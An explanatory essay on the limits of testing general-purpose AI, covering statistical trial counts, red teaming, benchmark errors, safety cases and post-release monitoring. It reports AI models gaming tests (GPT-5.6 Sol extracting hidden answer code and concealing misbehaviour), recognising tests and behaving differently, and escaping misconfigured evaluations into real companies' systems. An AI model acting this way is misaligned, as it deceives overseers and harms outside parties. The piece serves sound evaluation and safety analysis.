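Suppose a developer could list 1,000 uses of its model and wanted to show that the model fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts at each. By the rule of three, each use needs 30,000 trials without a failure, or 30 million in total. A computer could run them quickly, but somebody has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. If an expert spent five minutes on each answer, the judging would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,250 people.

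Even this would leave some bad uses undetected. If the model's failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 for every use, about 50 of the 1,000 uses would, by luck, show no failures in 30,000 trials. A use with a failure rate slightly above the limit could pass in the same way. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 uses are within the limit, the developer would need about 99,000 trials of each without a failure, or 99 million in total.

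Even a good model would also be unlikely to produce such a record. If it failed once in 100,000 attempts, a tenth of the failure rate the developer wants to rule out, about 260 of the 1,000 uses would still produce at least one failure in 30,000 trials each.

The developer could save work by spreading 30,000 trials across all 1,000 uses. If none of them failed, the developer could say that the average failure rate was no higher than one in 10,000. But the model could have that average while failing one time in ten at a single use and never at the other 999. That would be dangerous if the single use were checking doses of medicine.

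The trials also give no direct evidence about uses that nobody listed. A model may pass every test as a tutor and a travel planner, and then a farmer may ask it which pesticides are safe to mix. Good results on the listed uses are some reason for optimism, because many tasks draw on the same skills. But the 1,000 uses are not a random sample of everything people will do with the model, so nobody can calculate how much reassurance those results give about a new use.

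Attackers undermine the rule of three, which assumes that the inputs in testing resemble the inputs in use. If one message in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, thirty million random trials have only about a 3% chance of including such a message. But an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, and the safeguards will fail every time.

Developers therefore use "red teams", groups of people or automated systems that attack a model on purpose. They are much better than random trials at finding such weaknesses because they can adapt their attacks to the model. But Bengio and colleagues report that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. If a team finds nothing in two weeks, that shows only that any weaknesses are hard for that team to find in that time, and millions of users will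 have longer to find them.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system does in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. Many of these tests are benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Bengio and colleagues find that benchmarks often don't measure the ability they are meant to. For instance, a model may answer multiple-choice questions using a shortcut that would not help it in real work. They also find that a good score does not reliably predict good behaviour after release, citing two studies as examples.

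In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied a change that many companies might make without expecting it to affect accuracy. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the models' answers in a warmer tone while keeping the content, and retrained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and retrained models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

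The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions and 4.9 points higher on general knowledge, and averaged 7.4 points higher overall. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which Bengio and colleagues repeat, so readers of either summary may expect a larger effect than the average.)

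On two widely used benchmarks, of broad knowledge and of mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals. The only clear exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained two of the models to sound cold instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the warmth, rather than retraining in general, seems to have caused the errors.

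A company that made its chatbot friendlier and reran those two benchmarks would probably have noticed nothing. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only after release. The study doesn't quite show that, because the researchers found the errors in a laboratory using existing question sets. A developer could have found them before release if it had thought to check medical accuracy after changing the tone and to include sad users in the test.

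The other study concerns a telephone assistant that gives patients information, follows up after appointments and handles paperwork, but does not diagnose. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025), 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluated more than 307,000 calls. Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence that models with strong benchmark scores can still give unsafe or ambiguous answers. The study itself concludes, more hopefully, that rigorous testing works. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early version to 96.8%, 98.8% and finally 99.4% in later ones, as the developer fixed the faults the clinicians found.

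Hippocratic AI, the assistant's developer, ran the study, and its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), presented the method in a company post with the same title. Because the company was testing its own product, the figures call for caution, though such a large exercise is hard to dismiss. The company reports that severe safety concerns fell to 0.00% of cases, but a rate that rounds to 0.00% could be as high as one in 20,000. Severe concerns had also risen from 0.06% to 0.10% between earlier versions, so a model can improve on average without improving on its worst errors.

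The assistant was easier to test than the model inside it because the company had restricted its purpose. Nurses can recognize good advice after an appointment. If the company had also offered the same model as a lawyer, a tutor and a programmer, testing it would have required thousands of other experts.

The evaluation gap also exists because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. Running more trials of the same kind will not solve this problem, because they would only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

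### When the measurements are wrong

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, meaning cases where the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

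| How METR scores an attempt that involved cheating | Length of task completed half the time | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

These estimates range from a long working day to nearly seven working weeks. A model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding all such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

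METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely more heavily on the developer's measurements because its own had failed. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

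Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised researchers to stop relying on a popular coding test, which it described as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have learned from the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

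Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding test for AI models, were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the records of the software projects the tasks came from.

The same trouble has affected FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

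Errors like these can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores 60% or more on a test of hacking, but 30% of the tasks are broken and impossible to pass. A model that can do 80% of the working tasks will score 56%, so the developer will treat it as safe. If the model has seen the answers in training, it will instead look more capable than it is. An outsider who knows only the score can't tell which has happened, or whether both have.

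Code and mathematics are among the easiest subjects to mark, since a program either runs correctly or doesn't and most mathematics problems have one right answer. Experts wrote the tests in these subjects, and many other people used the results before anyone found how many tasks were faulty. Tests of whether a model gives balanced medical advice or could help a criminal probably contain at least as many mistakes, which would be harder to find.

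### When the test does the damage

Testing a general-purpose model can be harder to contain than crash-testing a car, which happens inside a building. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during misconfigured evaluations, and the break-in at Hugging Face also began with a test. The affected companies had not agreed to take part, so the harm fell on parties outside the test.

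Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to give it tools and a target and let it try. If a mistake leaves a route to the internet open, the model may attack a stranger's network while roughly following the test's instructions. Bengio and colleagues note that tests of other dangerous abilities can also require a model to take part in dangerous work, such as some tasks involved in developing weapons.

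The danger of realistic tests makes it harder to close the evaluation gap. A test on an isolated machine with an invented target is fairly safe, but the model may behave differently against a real company. A more realistic test gives the developer more information but is more dangerous if it goes wrong. Suppose one hacking trial in 10,000 escapes into a real network. The 30,000 trials that the rule of three requires for a single use would cause about three break-ins.

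Developers can reduce the risk by disconnecting the test machines from the internet and having a second team check the setup before each test. A law that required more testing but set no containment standards could increase the harm to outsiders.

### Two kinds of AI in one police force

Police forces use both narrow and general-purpose AI, so policing shows what changes when a public service moves from the first to the second. A force might use one system to match faces and a general-purpose model to summarise witness statements, sort incoming reports and draft intelligence assessments. Relins and Birks compare how thoroughly a force could check each kind.

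| What the force needs to know | Narrow system, such as face matching | General-purpose model that writes summaries |
|---|---|---|
| How often is it wrong? | Count the errors on examples with known answers | Somebody has to judge each summary, and there is no agreed standard |
| Is it biased? | Compare error rates between groups of people | Look for patterns in the wording, such as calling one group "aggressive" and another "distressed" |
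| Why did it give this answer? | Vary the inputs and see which ones change the result | The model can offer an explanation, but it may not be the real reason |
| What does the officer have to decide? | Whether to act on the result, given the other evidence | Whether the whole analysis is sound |

Bias is especially hard to test for. Relins and Birks cite research on language models that passed standard tests for prejudice, which use fairly direct questions. But indirect tests on the same models found associations between race and crime, and these affected the models' decisions. A police force that relied on the direct tests would have been falsely reassured.

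Many official guidelines answer such worries by requiring an officer to review what the model writes. Relins and Birks argue that this defeats the purpose of using the model. To notice that a summary omits something important, the officer has to read the whole file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Language models are very good at producing convincing summaries, and an officer who doesn't read the file can judge only whether the summary sounds convincing.

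Guidelines also tend to call for more care when the stakes are high, but staff may not know the stakes when they use the model. A summary of a minor incident can look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

Relins and Birks recommend that police forces choose a narrow tool where one is enough, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is evidence about particular police tasks. They draw on other people's research and did not test a model in a police force, so their paper is better evidence that certain checks are missing than of how often the models make mistakes. They also accept that narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice.

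The argument about human review is probably too strong. Officers can learn how reliable the summaries are by checking a random sample. Suppose a force produces 10,000 summaries in a year, and officers read the full files behind 300 chosen at random. If they find no serious errors, the force can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the summaries contain one, and the officers will have repeated only 3% of the work. They would still need to agree on what a serious error is, and the result would apply only to that task and that version of the model. Supervisors also couldn't use it to determine whether a particular summary contains a serious error.

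### Making a smaller claim

A developer that can't show its model is safe in every use may still be able to show that the model is unlikely to cause one particular harm. Companies in nuclear power and aviation often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in stated conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers of advanced AI could use them.

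A safety case states the objective the system must meet, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The reader should assume the system is unsafe unless the case persuades them otherwise. A developer that has run all the usual tests hasn't yet made a safety case, because it still has to explain why the results mean the risk is acceptable.

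Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the objective is a chance of less than one in 10 million a year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years of operation without such an event to show this by counting. The sketch instead argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause one. It allows for the improvements that users might get from the model over the following year, and requires a new safety case once they have gone beyond that. (The sketch is only an illustration, and its creators do not claim it would be good enough for a real system.)

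Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability makes the problem of generality much smaller. It doesn't matter how many ways there are to ask a model for help with a weapon if it can't give useful help in response to any of them. But somebody still has to identify the right abilities and measure them properly. If the benchmark is faulty or the testers gave up too early, the conclusion can be false even if the argument is logical. This approach also stops working once a model has the dangerous ability, because the developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold against people who are trying to defeat them.

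Critics say safety cases in other industries give a false sense of security because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases work, although most people who use them think they do. The strongest reason to ask for a safety case is that an outsider can point to a missing step in an argument more easily than to something missing from a list of test scores.

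### Proofs and explanations

A mathematical proof would avoid the need to count failures, because it covers every case at once. Adamczewski and Bloom show in *FrontierMath Erdős* how powerful proof can be when people can state a claim exactly. They gave five AI models 68 unsolved mathematical problems and required each solution in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The best model solved about two. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so people can accept those solutions without trusting the model or knowing how it found them.

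Safety claims, such as Anthropic's about CB-2, are rarely exact enough for the proof assistant Lean to check. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

Engineers can prove more limited claims about the ordinary software around a model. For example, they might prove that a program never makes a payment over $500 without a person's approval, whatever the model outputs. If the proof's assumptions about the computer are true, this guarantee is valuable because it limits the damage from a single mistake. But the model could still send $499 to a fraudster, perhaps several times.

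Another way to avoid counting failures would be to look inside the model to see how it produces its answers, as an engineer can inspect a bridge or an engine. Researchers call this interpretability. Training sets billions or trillions of numbers in a large model, and what the model learns is spread across many of them. Researchers have identified some patterns that correspond to particular ideas, but Bengio and colleagues report that the methods depend on major simplifications and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

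Interpretability may be more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Researchers might find a pattern that makes a model favour one ethnic group, but if they don't, the pattern may be absent or their method may have missed it. Customers who reach a commercial model over the internet can't look inside it, so outsiders can use interpretability only if the developer gives them access.

### Watching the model in use

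Monitoring after release avoids some of the guesswork because it shows how people use a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep audits, automatic monitoring of the things that change quickly, and fresh reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

Monitoring can also collect far more evidence than testing. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a model and one in a million goes seriously wrong. A monitor that read every conversation would encounter about 300 such failures in a month, compared with about 30 in 30 million test trials, but it would have to recognise them. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day along with the ten correct ones, a far higher share of false alarms than the sepsis alarm produced.

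A record of a conversation doesn't show what the user did next, and the developer can't see conversations with downloaded copies of the model. The developer usually holds the records, so outsiders have to ask it for access. Monitoring, like pooling injury records, also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

OpenAI's monitoring found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI told METR. METR finds this somewhat reassuring because it thinks OpenAI would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. It would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model might only have learned to hide them. METR adds that a test before release can't settle whether it has, and that finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a braking system,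 which can't adapt to the people watching it.

### AI that helps with the checking

AI can do some of the work that makes full testing so expensive. In the review of FrontierMath, for example, AI helped find errors in problems that experts had already vetted, and people then checked what it flagged. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also analyse or summarise material a company considers too sensitive to show an auditor. The auditor would learn what the records contained without reading them, which would ease some of the conflict between secrecy and outside checks.

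An auditor that uses AI has to know how often the AI is wrong. People can check the errors it reports, but the ones it misses are much harder to find. An auditor could plant 100 known errors among the records and count how many the AI catches, but the AI may be worse at catching errors that nobody has thought of. It may also share the faults of the model it is checking. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models can process information in similar ways and have the same weaknesses, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inspectors.

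### One check for many products

Generality has one advantage for outsiders, because one examination of a shared model can serve many products. Suppose 100 companies build products on one model, and a thorough examination of it costs $5 million. If each company paid for its own examination, together they would spend $500 million to learn roughly the same thing. If one trusted examiner did it once and each company spent another $200,000 checking its own product, the total would be $25 million. Small companies that could not afford $5 million would also benefit from the result.

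Examining a general-purpose model saves work only if the findings also hold for the products built on it. Relins and Birks argue that a model's faults usually carry over to a product, however specialised the product looks. A finding that the model is safe is less likely to carry over, because a customer may retrain the model or use it for something the examiner never considered.

The experiment with warm models suggests that some good test results survive retraining better than others. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so earlier tests of refusals would still have been a fair guide, though earlier tests of medical accuracy would not. Ibrahim and colleagues note that other kinds of retraining can weaken refusals too, so these also need retesting after a large change. Developers could help by stating which results they expect to survive retraining and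 which ones customers need to test again.
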